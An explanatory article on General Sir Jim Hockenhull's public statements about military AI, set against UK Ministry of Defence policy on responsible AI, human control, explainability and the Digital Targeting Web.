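# General Sir Jim Hockenhull on responsible military AI and human control

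## Hockenhull's posts and the ministry's rules for military AI

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a former British Army officer who ran Britain's military intelligence organisation and then the joint command for cyber operations, special forces and other specialist services. Both jobs involved the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do tasks which normally need human intelligence, often by learning from data. Armed forces use AI to sort surveillance images, plan routes and suggest courses of action, and some weapons use it to find targets. Hockenhull has spoken publicly only occasionally about what makes such use moral, lawful and accountable. The Ministry of Defence sets the detailed rules, which help explain his remarks.

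### A career in intelligence

Hockenhull joined the Intelligence Corps in 1986, after studying politics at the University of York. His official biography, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, lists ten years on operational tours, an exchange with the US Army and a secondment to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. He was Chief of Defence Intelligence from December 2018 to May 2022. He may be best known for the decision during that time to declassify and publish British intelligence on Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. He discussed that decision in 2026 in The Record's *Britain’s next war won’t be an away game*.

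Hockenhull became Commander of Strategic Command in May 2022. It ran services shared by the Navy, Army and Air Force. The military news outlet Forces News lists intelligence, digital and communication systems, cyber, special forces and medical care among them. On 1 September 2025 the ministry reshaped it into Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC). The Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Cyber & Specialist Operations Command*, describes a fourth military command beside the three services, with more than 26,000 specialists. The following week, Hockenhull introduced himself as its "first Commander" in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull’s DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech* (2025), given at a London arms fair. The Ministry of Defence's *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan appointed new Commander* gives March 2026 as his successor's start date. Hockenhull left the military that June, according to ICAEW's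 *Guest speaker biography*, a note for the accountancy institute's annual dinner.

### Who was in charge of AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), its plan for adopting AI across the armed forces, divided responsibility for AI within the ministry and put nobody in charge of it as a whole. Head office set policy, while the services and other business units pursued the kinds of AI that suited them. Strategic Command had to make AI-enabled equipment work together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and lead the more detailed work on responsible use among military practitioners and operators. That second task was the closest the strategy came to giving Hockenhull's command an ethics role.

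Overall policy stayed with head office. The 2nd Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, was responsible for AI policy and the ethical framework, and oversaw AI activity together with the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit defined the ethical approach and risk thresholds on the 2nd Permanent Secretary's behalf. Technical questions went to the Defence AI Centre, which CSOC did not run. By August 2026 the centre answered to the ministry's digital chief in the National Armaments Director Group, which buys and maintains equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*.

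Hockenhull still oversaw a lot of AI work. While he was Chief of Defence Intelligence, his organisation was building up a programme, described in the strategy, in which service personnel learned to code, took postgraduate data science courses and applied open-source algorithms to intelligence problems. Hockenhull told his audience in 2025 that at CSOC he answered to the Chief of the Defence Staff and to ministers for a command that used machine learning to speed up decisions. CSOC was also the lead command for targeting, including the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons.

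In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence's internal rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), introduced a more formal duty. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* made the heads of the ministry's large budget-holding organisations responsible for arrangements to keep their own use of AI within the rules. That description fits the commander of Strategic Command, so he was answerable for applying the policy in his own organisation, but the rules gave him no power to set it for others.

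Hockenhull did not write these documents. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, signed the foreword to the strategy, which came out on 15 June 2022, about a month after Hockenhull took over Strategic Command. Alison Stevenson, the Director General Delivery & Strategy, signed the foreword to JSP 936, which her post owned. The documents' wording is evidence of the rules Hockenhull worked under, not of his personal views.

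### Ambitious, safe and responsible

The Ministry of Defence published the policy's central ethical statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), alongside the strategy. Each word in the title stands for a commitment.

"Ambitious" commits the ministry to use AI wherever it is the right tool, from offices to weapons, and to explore bold ideas instead of rejecting them at the planning stage. The statement compares AI with electricity. Planners of a major system start with what they want it to do, and manage the hazards of electric power through design, manufacture and use. The ministry wants to treat AI the same way because it expects limits fixed in advance to be arbitrary and soon out of date. It accepts that some concepts may turn out to be impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. But the approach relies almost entirely on later checks, so weak checks would undermine the policy.

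"Safe" means the ministry applies its existing safety rules to AI. Where it is exempt from UK safety law, its policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law requires, so far as practicable. The Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces regulations, and its accident branch can investigate when something goes wrong.

"Responsible" covers both law and ethics. The ministry promises to follow UK and international law, including international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It also has five ethical principles, which it developed over 18 months with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and more than 100 outside experts and other stakeholders. The principles apply to all defence AI, from personnel software to missiles, and do not change existing legal duties.

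### The five principles

Human-centricity means that the ministry must weigh an AI system's good and bad effects on people for as long as the system exists. Those people include its own personnel, civilians and the targets of an attack. For example, a robot that uses AI to defuse bombs keeps soldiers away from the bomb, but the team behind it must also consider what happens to families nearby if the AI assesses the device incorrectly.

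Under the principle of responsibility, humans answer for what a system does, and the means of controlling it must be clear from development to disposal. If one company builds a drone, another supplies its image-recognition software and an army unit flies it, an identifiable person must own the risk for each part. Before accepting responsibility for the drone, an officer must be satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the danger.

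How much understanding a person needs depends on their job. An analyst whose software marks vehicles in satellite pictures doesn't need to follow the mathematics, but does need to know that the software performs badly when there is cloud cover. The strategy includes a real example from KILPECK, a data programme for intelligence analysts, where a "model card" accompanies the code they run and explains what it does to the data.

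Bias and harm mitigation requires the people responsible for a system to look for unintended bias or harm and reduce it, including when the system learns or is used somewhere new. A tool trained on pictures of one country's roads might mistake another country's farm vehicles for military ones. The people responsible must check for that error before anyone relies on the tool there.

The reliability principle requires proof that a system works as intended, copes with the unexpected and resists interference. Even if a route planner for supply convoys does well on an exercise in England, its developers have to test whether it works when an enemy jams the satellite signal or feeds it false data.

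The principles can conflict with each other and with military need, and the Ministry of Defence tells teams that they will almost always have to strike a balance. For instance, the crew of a ship under attack may not have time to read a warning that includes a full explanation.

### Human involvement in weapons

The policy's one firm requirement for weapons is "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The Ministry of Defence adds that the United Kingdom neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons that do those three things without such involvement.

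People can be involved without approving each shot, by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. In the ministry's example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than any human could react. Requiring a human decision for every shot could leave the crew defenceless. People would instead exercise control earlier, for example by deciding where the system may operate, for how long and against what kinds of object.

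This is the main reason the policy sets no single level of control. Systems also differ widely in how much they do on their own. The strategy sets out a five-step scale, from equipment that a human operates throughout to systems that make independent decisions within goals humans have set. Under the strategy, the right degree of oversight depends on the design, the mission and the setting. The ministry does not assume that more autonomy makes a better weapon, and by default it pairs people with machines.

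The ban on fully autonomous weapons relies on the word "context-appropriate", so it has no definite meaning until somebody decides what a given context requires. JSP 936 uses a stronger phrase, "meaningful human control", but says that people achieve it through context-appropriate involvement. It contains no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its work, not on what the work is. The outcome therefore depends on the people who judge each case and the procedure they follow.

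### From principles to procedure

JSP 936 supplies most of that procedure. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. It covers decision aids as well as weapons, but excludes low-risk systems such as ordinary office software. Teams must identify everyone a system may affect, define the conditions in which it is meant to work, and test it within those conditions and at their edges. They must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and machines, so that humans remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until the right level of the organisation has reviewed it.

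Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. An organisation such as Strategic Command could approve minor and moderate risks itself. A major risk requires ministry-level oversight, for example by the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the 2nd Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as planned. A dangerous system could therefore score low if its safeguards look good on paper, so it matters a lot whether anyone has shown that they work.

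Each organisation also needs a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader who makes sure that it has the right processes, training and routes for raising concerns. The organisation's board must send the 2nd Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence. By the time the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations, including CSOC, had nominated an officer. These officers do not build, test or certify AI systems, or run operations. Their appointment shows that an organisation has someone responsible for the process, but it does not show that a particular system is safe. In the same report, the ministry called its implementation "formative" and named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest difficulty. A year earlier, the cover note to JSP 936 had described the rules as an "aiming point" because many of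 the supporting tools were still in development.

Outside advice comes from the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry set up in 2021. Its members are officials, officers and specialists in computing, ethics and law. They scrutinise the ministry's approach and advise the 2nd Permanent Secretary, who chairs the panel. The panel helped to shape the five principles, but it cannot take decisions or block a project, and as of June 2022 it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. In May 2024 officials asked it to comment on early efforts to apply JSP 936, and the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency gave briefings (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). Hockenhull's deputy, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, held Strategic Command's seat, according to the January 2024 membership list (Ministry of Defence, 2024).

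### Accountability, control, assurance and law

Discussions of military AI often run four ideas together, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing another.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person to answer for a decision and its results. Human control is a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop what a system does. If a commander signs for every target that a piece of software proposes, but the targets come too fast to examine, the commander is clearly accountable for the strikes but has little control over them beyond signing.

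Assurance is evidence that a system will perform safely and as intended in the conditions where people will use it. The Ministry of Defence concedes in JSP 936 that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output, so it relies heavily on testing to establish how the system performs overall. Where AI replaces a human task, developers may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. Human control does not provide assurance, because an operator may be able to switch off a drone at any moment without knowing how it will behave in snow if nobody has tested it there.

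Legal compliance is a separate matter. International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, lawyers must also review whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances before the United Kingdom adopts it. Even if a missile passes that review, performs as tested and strikes the building its operator chose, the attack is unlawful if the operator knew that the building was full of civilians and that the military gain was slight.

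## What he told Forces News about AI in decisions that can kill

Hockenhull's fullest known public statement on the ethics of military AI takes up a few paragraphs of the Forces News story *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*. In the interview, which he gave while Commander of Strategic Command, he mainly argued that people who make decisions that could kill need to understand any AI that contributes to those decisions.

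### The interview and its date

The interview almost certainly dates from January 2024, and Forces News spread it over several stories. The first, *Top UK general says decision to publish Putin's Ukraine invasion plan*, came out "almost two years" after the Russian invasion of February 2022 and said the rest would follow within a week. It also mentioned a new warning about war with Russia from the NATO admiral Rob Bauer, which Heren (2024) reported on 18 January in *NATO urges civilians in the West to prepare for all-out war*. Forces News' *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, a profile from the same interview, includes a photograph of him with 25 January 2024 in its caption. He covered much of the same ground with the same interviewer, Sian Grzeszczyk, in BFBS Radio's *What is Strategic Command?*, which podcast listings for BFBS, the forces broadcaster behind Forces News, date to 29 January. The AI story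 therefore probably appeared in late January or early February.

By then the five ethical principles were about 19 months old, but JSP 936 was still some ten months away.

The story is an edited extract. Forces News also released a longer video, *Full in-depth interview with head of Strategic Command*, in which AI was one of several subjects. In one printed quotation, Hockenhull says that "we need to both" exploit the opportunities of AI, but the second half of the "both" is missing. It was probably his next quoted remark, about guarding against risks, which appears under a new subheading.

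His quoted words are good evidence of the reasons he chose to give a military audience. Omissions are much weaker evidence, because the story leaves out the questions and an editor may have cut some of the answers. He was also a serving officer discussing a subject on which the ministry had a published policy, so readers can't tell from the interview whether he was expressing his own convictions or the official line.

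### From finding targets to understanding AI

The reporter paraphrases Hockenhull as saying that AI helps analysts identify targets, and quotes him describing the gain as "pace and accuracy". He added that AI was moving analysis "up the value chain", a business phrase that probably means software does more of the searching while analysts spend more time working out what the results mean.

"We make decisions which could involve people being killed," Hockenhull told Forces News. He said anyone making such a decision needs "surety" that they are making it "accurately and properly". He didn't explain how the two words differ, but they appear to be separate standards. A commander who strikes a suspected missile launcher has decided accurately if it was one. To decide properly, the commander must also have had the authority to strike, followed the law and considered the people nearby.

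Hockenhull concluded that when the armed forces bring AI into "those decision-making chains", they must understand "how the AI is working and what the AI is doing". The word "chains" makes this requirement broad, because it covers software that influences a decision without being connected to a weapon, such as software that selects which 50 of 10,000 images an analyst looks at.

He gave a moral reason as well as a practical one. He said the ethical use of AI was "fundamentally important" and "We are a moral organisation", but offered no evidence for that description. The moral reason explains why he would care about a wrongful death that did Britain no military harm, though a commander can't judge from good intentions whether software works. He also wanted the armed forces to act in an "appropriate and proportionate manner". Proportionality has a precise meaning in the law of armed conflict,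 but his quoted remarks don't mention the law, so he may have meant the everyday sense of the word.

The other danger he raised was "others seeking to use AI in ways to affect our capabilities". He gave no example. Hockenhull wanted Britain to exploit the technology, but in the published quotations he never used the threat as a reason to lower its standards, though people often point to adversaries when they argue for fewer restrictions on military AI.

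### His words and the five principles

The table compares his remarks with the principles that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022.

| Principle | What Hockenhull said | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Decisions could lead to "people being killed", and action should be "proportionate" | Partial: he recognised the effect on people, but not which people or how to weigh harm to them |
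| Responsibility | "We make decisions" | Implied: people decide, but he identified no responsible person |
| Understanding | The armed forces must understand "how the AI is working" | Explicit |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Nothing about bias | Absent, apart from the general concern about killing |
| Reliability | Decisions need "surety" and must be accurate | Close to explicit, but without any mention of testing |

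Bias is the most noticeable gap, because it can cause the inaccuracy that worried him. Little of the conversation was published, so the gap doesn't show that he thought bias unimportant.

### What he left open

Hockenhull said "we" throughout the interview. If an AI tool labels a bus as a troop carrier and a commander orders a strike on it, "we" could mean the analyst, the commander, the officer who accepted the tool into service or the company that trained it. The Ministry of Defence later ruled in JSP 936 that the operator is not solely responsible for how a system behaves, and that someone must also answer for factors such as whether the training data is correct. That is fairer to the operator, but it can make it harder for an outsider to find out who answers for a death. The issue was still under discussion nearly two years after the interview, when the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP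 meeting* (2025) recorded a suggestion to the ministry that case studies could show who makes decisions about AI.

He also didn't say whether a human must approve each strike. "We make decisions" could equally describe a person choosing each target or a person setting limits in advance, and ministry policy allows both. His later remarks to The Record about acting without further review suggest he didn't expect a second human check every time.

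He also did not say what evidence would provide surety. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use a system, and to show that the system meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, teams following the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners also document the risks and environment of the whole system on a "system card", because a record of the model alone gives too little information.

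### Does accuracy require understanding?

Hockenhull's argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody can be sure of a system they don't understand, which is false as a general rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good grounds to, because they could see that it relieved pain. A commander could similarly rely on a target detector that had performed well in enough tests. The Ministry of Defence takes much the same view in JSP 936.

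However, test results hold only under conditions like those of the test, and in war the enemy tries to change them. Nobody is trying to make aspirin fail, but missile crews cover their launchers, move them at night and build decoys. If analysts know that a detector relies mainly on the shape of the launch tube, they can predict that a tarpaulin might hide a real launcher and that a length of pipe might create a false one. Without that knowledge, they would find out only if somebody had thought to test for it. So Hockenhull's warning about adversaries is a better reason for understanding AI than the one he gave.

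His word "properly" gives another reason. A detector may be right 98% of the time, but a commander has to decide about one vehicle, and the detector may be wrong about that one. According to *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, people can't exercise informed judgement unless they understand what the AI is doing and why. That goes too far, because an analyst who checks a flagged vehicle against live video is exercising judgement, whatever they know about the software. But when there is no video and no time, the analyst may have only their knowledge of the system to rely on.

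Good tests and clear explanations may not be enough for people to trust military AI. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that trust also depends on changes to military organisation and command. For example, a junior analyst who spots a false alarm needs a way to stop a strike based on it.

Hockenhull's argument supports requiring commanders to know how well a system performs, where it stops working and how an enemy could fool it. It doesn't show that they also need to know how the system reaches each answer.

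### Can a commander understand a complex model?

The phrase "how the AI is working" could refer to the mechanism inside the model or to how well the model is doing its job.

If Hockenhull meant the mechanism, he was asking for something a commander often can't have. An image-recognition model typically labels a picture using millions of numbers learned from examples, not rules written by an engineer. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, calls AI "opaque" when it is unclear how or why it reaches certain decisions. Even the developers may not know, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, so a general with a few minutes to decide is unlikely to work it out.

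Researchers in "explainable AI" are trying to close this gap. One common technique highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the label. If the highlighted area is a shadow beside the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that such methods let users understand a system's support well enough to take responsibility for acting on it.

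The evidence for that optimism is thin. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre knew of no evidence that AI labels on images reduce errors or improve ethical decisions, partly because little testing had been done. An explanation could even do harm by making a wrong label more convincing.

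If Hockenhull meant performance, his demand is achievable and close to Ministry of Defence policy. The ministry accepts "black box" systems, whose reasoning people can't fully explain, if it can audit the system or its outputs. The audit has to satisfy the people who are formally accountable, which gives them a lot of discretion. A commander who is easily satisfied could let a poor system through.

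Another card in the same training set, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, divides the required knowledge by role. Developers need to know the model's design and where its data came from, operators need to know its limits and how it fails, and decision-makers need a broader knowledge of its capabilities and risks. "We understand" can then be true of an organisation even if no single member understands everything. The danger is that the knowledge doesn't reach the person who needs it. For example, a commander using the model in Norway may not know that the training pictures contained no snow, even though a developer does.

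### An analyst and a flagged vehicle

Suppose an analyst opens a drone image and sees a box around a large vehicle beside a farmhouse. The software has labelled it "missile launcher", with a confidence score of 0.87. Before passing it on as a possible target, the analyst would have to know:

- which other labels the model could have chosen, since a model that has never seen a mobile crane may call it a launcher because nothing else fits better
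- whether anyone has checked the scores against real results, because 0.87 does not automatically mean an 87% chance of being right
- whether the model's tests covered this camera, season and terrain, as well as camouflage and decoys
- how often its flags turn out to be wrong in this particular area
- when the drone took the picture, and whether the vehicle could have moved since
- which other sources point to a launcher, and whether they are independent of the software
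- how to reject the flag, and who would see the objection

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a case that involves the first two items. A submarine's AI encounters a whaling boat of a type it apparently can't recognize. It could label the boat as military just because that score is slightly higher than the civilian one. To address this, the paper requires the system to detect and report its own uncertainty.

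It is easy to overlook how many of the detector's flags will be wrong in a particular area. Suppose it finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, it will flag nine or ten launchers and about 50 harmless vehicles, so roughly five out of six flags will be wrong. The analyst can work this out without knowing how the model works, but needs the test results and a reasonable estimate of the local traffic.

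Independent sources are harder to find than they seem. If a second analyst reports a launcher after seeing the software's label, that report may only repeat the software's mistake. The Ministry of Defence recommends in JSP 936 that teams identify alternative sources, and where they come from, whenever AI advises an operator.

Even if the vehicle is a launcher, the commander still has to find out who is in the farmhouse.

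## What he said about speed, trust and law in speeches and in 2026

In his speeches and press statements from 2020 to 2025, Hockenhull mostly talked about AI as a way for Britain to work faster than its adversaries. He mentioned ethics only briefly, and in the published texts he doesn't explain what a person should check before AI contributes to an attack. He came closer to addressing that question in 2026, after leaving the Army, when The Record asked him about the Digital Targeting Web.

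### Speeches and statements from 2020 to 2024

At a press briefing at Defence Intelligence's Cambridgeshire base in September 2020, Hockenhull warned that adversaries were investing in AI and machine learning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face* (2020). He condemned the recklessness of hostile states, citing the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, but his published remarks include nothing about the standards Britain's own AI should meet.

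A year later, in a speech at the DSEI arms fair, he said "we talk a good game" on AI and cloud computing. He added that, with limited exceptions, British defence had got nowhere near exploiting their potential. The quotation comes from Monch's *OSINT, AI, Machine Learning* (2021), a trade-press report of the speech. Janes' *UK to deploy more intelligence personnel to monitor Russia and China* (2021) dates the speech to 16 September.

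According to the magazine Military Technology (2021), Hockenhull preferred the word "automation" because companies sometimes oversold what they called true AI. His analysts had more data than they could manage, and he expected mature tools, including machine learning, to help them first. He thought "real" AI would come later and bring challenges including fragility and ethics.

Accounts of the speech differ on one other challenge in that list. Military Technology printed "exploitability", while DSEI's *Keynote*, published by the fair's organiser, has "explicability". If he said "explicability", meaning how far people can explain a system's results, he was already worried about understanding AI more than two years before he spoke to Forces News. But the organiser's text is unreliable here, because it has him "investing heavily in information" where the magazine has "automation". His next remark,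 about choosing the word "automation" carefully, shows that the magazine is right on that point. "Exploitability" also makes sense, as a worry that enemies could take advantage of the system.

His most awkward remark about law came in a 2022 RUSI webinar, which the ministry published that December as *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*. After describing AI and commercial software increasing "the speed of action" in Ukraine, he said that Britain should worry more about the consequences of moving too slowly and less about making sure "we always comply with legislative policy". He probably had bureaucratic rules in mind, although the remark alone sounds like permission to break the law. He was discussing the use of open sources, such as social media posts and commercial satellite pictures, and went on to ask for more financial freedom and different partnerships.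 Even so, he presented compliance as something to weigh against speed, which the ministry's policy on AI does not do.

In the same talk he raised the ethics of Ukrainian civilians reporting Russian positions by phone, saying there were "some challenges around the ethical and moral position of this". He didn't explain them, but one is presumably that civilians who report positions may themselves be targeted.

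By the next arms fair, AI had become part of his argument about productivity. In *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote* (2023), he said that the Defence AI Centre would help to deliver the Defence AI Strategy, and that AI offered "significant opportunity for Defence, and not a little challenge too", but he didn't explain the challenge. He also said that more accurate data would increase the "velocity" of decisions, which treats accuracy and speed as improving together. A better sensor often does improve both, but a check adds time to a decision.

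Two of his remarks from this period are about international relationships and cyber capabilities, though they look like comments on AI safety. When he said "You can't surge trust!" in the 2023 speech, he meant that Britain must build relationships with other countries before a war starts. In a speech at RUSI on 15 February 2024, published as *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*, he wanted to give commanders "assurance", by which he meant confidence that cyber capabilities would be available when and where their plans required them. He didn't mention AI in that speech, although he had discussed its ethics with Forces News a few weeks earlier.

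His clearest early comment on legal limits also concerned cyber operations. At a 2023 conference, he said that adversaries gain an advantage from "not having to play by the rule of law", according to The Record's *UK National Cyber Force operations to become 'more embedded' with policing* (2023). He asked how Britain could turn its own constraints into an advantage, and suggested working with the technology industry.

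### The Digital Targeting Web in 2025

At DSEI in September 2025, Hockenhull gave his fullest account of the Digital Targeting Web, the programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons. In the ministry's example, quoted by The Stack, a sensor in space identifies a threat, which an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then disables.

The web has a shared digital foundation and software that combines intelligence and targeting data, and it includes existing programmes such as the Army's ASGARD and RAPSTONE, the Navy's Strike Net and the RAF's NEXUS. Hockenhull stressed that it is not a single product and that no single company would supply it. He expected a series of smaller investments, with significant further money in 2027, and said that the web would transform British warfighting by 2030.

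In this account, AI is meant to combine the data and deliver "speed, insight, and precision". Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle and a listening post picks up a military radio signal from the same valley. Software might combine the two reports and suggest that the vehicle is a command post. If the signal came from a building 300 metres away, the target is wrong even though both sensors worked properly. A commander who sees only the combined result may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

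Hockenhull didn't discuss errors of this kind. He said that Britain must make and carry out decisions "much, much faster and at greater scale than ever before", and that it couldn't increase lethality tenfold without using its data. He also said that the armed forces would be judged on whether they were going faster than their adversaries. That standard has no end point, because each side's improvement gives the other a reason to speed up again. The "surety" he had asked for in 2024 is a different standard, because a faster adversary doesn't make a doubtful target more certain.

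He mentioned ethics once, when he listed academics "exploring AI ethics" among the people whose help he wanted, and said nothing about the law of armed conflict or human control. He was asking companies at an arms fair for ideas, so the omission is weak evidence of his beliefs. But some of those companies would write the targeting software, and he could have told them what commanders needed to know about it.

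It is also unclear how much of the web he could control. He said CSOC's lead role gave it the authority to make targeting coherent across defence. According to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, the command was responsible for the web's results but had "limited authority to compel" others. The National Armaments Director Group was responsible for technical delivery, and each service for improving its own targeting. So if combined data led to a wrongful strike, the commander of CSOC would have to answer for a system that other organisations had largely built and operated.

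Three days after the speech, the ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for sharing classified information. In the announcement, *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* (2025), Hockenhull commits the ministry to using AI "to enhance our operational capabilities" and welcomes a secure place to keep sensitive data. He does not mention ethics, law or human control. The ministry also promises that critical data will stay "under direct UK control", where "control" refers to who holds the data.

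Hockenhull's colleague Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, CSOC's deputy commander, made the plainest statement on human command. In her *Keynote address* (2026), she said that AI would change warfare "not by replacing human command" but by accelerating work such as intelligence, planning and targeting. She also wanted to compress "days and hours into minutes and seconds". Hockenhull may well have agreed, but his published speeches contain no equivalent sentence about command.

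He may have said more in two other keynotes from 2025. Defence IQ's *General Sir Jim Hockenhull*, a conference agenda, lists AI and better decision-making among his topics for 30 April. Later that year he spoke at a RUSI conference on military technology. RUSI (2025) treated the conference keynotes as on the record, but its *Keynote Recording* is open only to people with a suitable account.

### Trust and law in the 2026 interview

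When he spoke to The Record, Hockenhull no longer had to represent the ministry, but he wasn't neutral about the targeting web. He said that he and his team had been among those pressing for the investment, and he was pleased that the government's Defence Investment Plan had funded it.

The interviewer compared the web with the Dowding System, which Britain used in 1940 to collect reports from radar stations and observers and direct fighters towards German aircraft. Hockenhull agreed that the logic was old but said the scale, speed and complexity were new. He recalled that in the Falklands in 1982, relatively few missiles had at times overwhelmed British defences, with catastrophic losses. He said there were now far more missiles and drones in Ukraine and the Middle East, and defenders needed to make sense of everything "fast enough for people and systems to act".

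He thought no service or country could manage this alone. He wanted a targeting web to link "anybody's sensor to anybody's shooter". For example, a Royal Navy system might detect a threat and a Dutch aircraft might strike it.

He said this "raises hard questions of trust and law". He imagined having to decide whether to use another country's information for an action that might kill someone, trusting that "their process was sound" and acting "without further review". With a missile on its way, there might be "no time for a second check". He said Britain already accepted this with some close partners and would have to do so "on a much larger scale". He didn't name the partners or describe the terms.

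He didn't mention AI in this answer, and the question would arise even if a Dutch sailor had identified the threat with binoculars. But in 2025 he had described AI as part of the software that combines the web's data. A British commander could therefore receive an ally's report without knowing whether a person or a model had classified the object as hostile, and trusting the ally would then include trusting its AI.

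Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A crew that must act within a minute to survive can do less than a planning staff with a day. Allies may also have different obligations. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so a process that satisfies American lawyers might not satisfy British ones.

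### Which check did he mean?

"Without further review" could refer to several kinds of human involvement:

- **Rechecking an ally's data:** a person or another sensor confirms that the object is what the ally says it is.
- **Human approval to fire:** a person decides whether to launch this weapon at this object.
- **Human limits set in advance:** people decide beforehand what a system may fire at and on whose data.

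Hockenhull spoke directly only about rechecking data. A commander can approve a launch without repeating the ally's work, and a weapon could fire without anyone's approval after a second radar automatically confirmed the target. His remark is therefore neither an endorsement of weapons that fire on their own nor a promise of human approval, so it doesn't answer the concerns that Overton (2026) raises in *Autonomous military targeting* about human control in Britain's plans.

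### Fifty seconds to decide

An example with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on time. Suppose a Dutch radar detects a missile 90 km from a British ship, flying straight at it at 1 km per second, so that it will arrive in 90 seconds. Sending the data to the ship takes 15 seconds and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the missile, so the crew has 90 − 15 − 25 = 50 seconds to decide. If they have to destroy the missile at least 10 km away, they have only 40 seconds.

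In 50 seconds an officer could glance at the ship's own radar and approve the launch, but would not have time to call the Dutch operations room and ask how its software had identified the object.

The time left changes quickly with the object's speed, if the other figures stay the same:

| Speed | Time until arrival | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km per second | 360 seconds | 320 seconds |
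| 1 km per second | 90 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 2 km per second | 45 seconds | 5 seconds |

With five seconds left, approval would be little more than a reflex, and ministry policy allows limits set beforehand for this kind of case. By contrast, an airliner cruises at about 0.25 km per second, so the crew would have more than five minutes to avoid the worst mistake. But if they rely on the Dutch radar for the object's speed, an error in that reading could make them think they have much less time than they do.

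The missile case is also unusually easy morally. If the target really is a missile, destroying it kills nobody on board, and waiting could kill the crew. Hockenhull's question was about an action that "may kill someone", which applies much more clearly to a strike on a crewed aircraft or a launch site. His reason for skipping the second check is strongest in cases like the missile, where the check matters least unless the ally has mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

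Suppose the same ally reports that a warehouse contains missiles, and British planners intend to strike it in six hours. The ship's crew had 50 seconds, but the planners have time to ask for the original pictures, find out whether AI labelled them, look for an independent source and consult a lawyer. Hockenhull's remarks about an inbound missile would not excuse them from taking these steps.

That time could be lost again if there are too many targets to review. If the ally sends 400 targets and ten people have six hours to review them, each target gets nine minutes of one person's attention. Even though no missile is approaching, a proper check may have become impossible because commanders chose to attack so many targets at once. Hockenhull wanted greater scale as well as speed, and he didn't say how many people should review the results. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast,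 Sylvia and Savill, 2026) recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards, which in this example would mean employing more reviewers or accepting fewer targets.

### Does this conflict with his demand for understanding?

Whether his 2026 position contradicts his earlier one depends on what kind of understanding he meant when he spoke to Forces News. The two conflict if he meant that a commander must examine the AI's reasoning before every attack. If knowing a system's performance and limits is enough, there is no conflict, because the armed forces can learn those months before anyone fires a missile.

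He probably expected the understanding to come earlier. Whether an ally's "process was sound" depends on how that ally usually works, which Britain can investigate in peacetime. In his 2023 speech he also wanted international partnerships to be "load-bearing" and "proven through exercising". But he never made the connection himself, and a commander can act on trust even if no one has investigated the ally's process.

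The earlier work would have to be quite specific to make up for the missing second check. Before accepting Dutch data, British officers would need to know how often the Dutch software labels harmless objects as hostile and how it performs when an enemy jams it. They would also need to agree on what "hostile" means and on who can suspend the arrangement if the data looks wrong.

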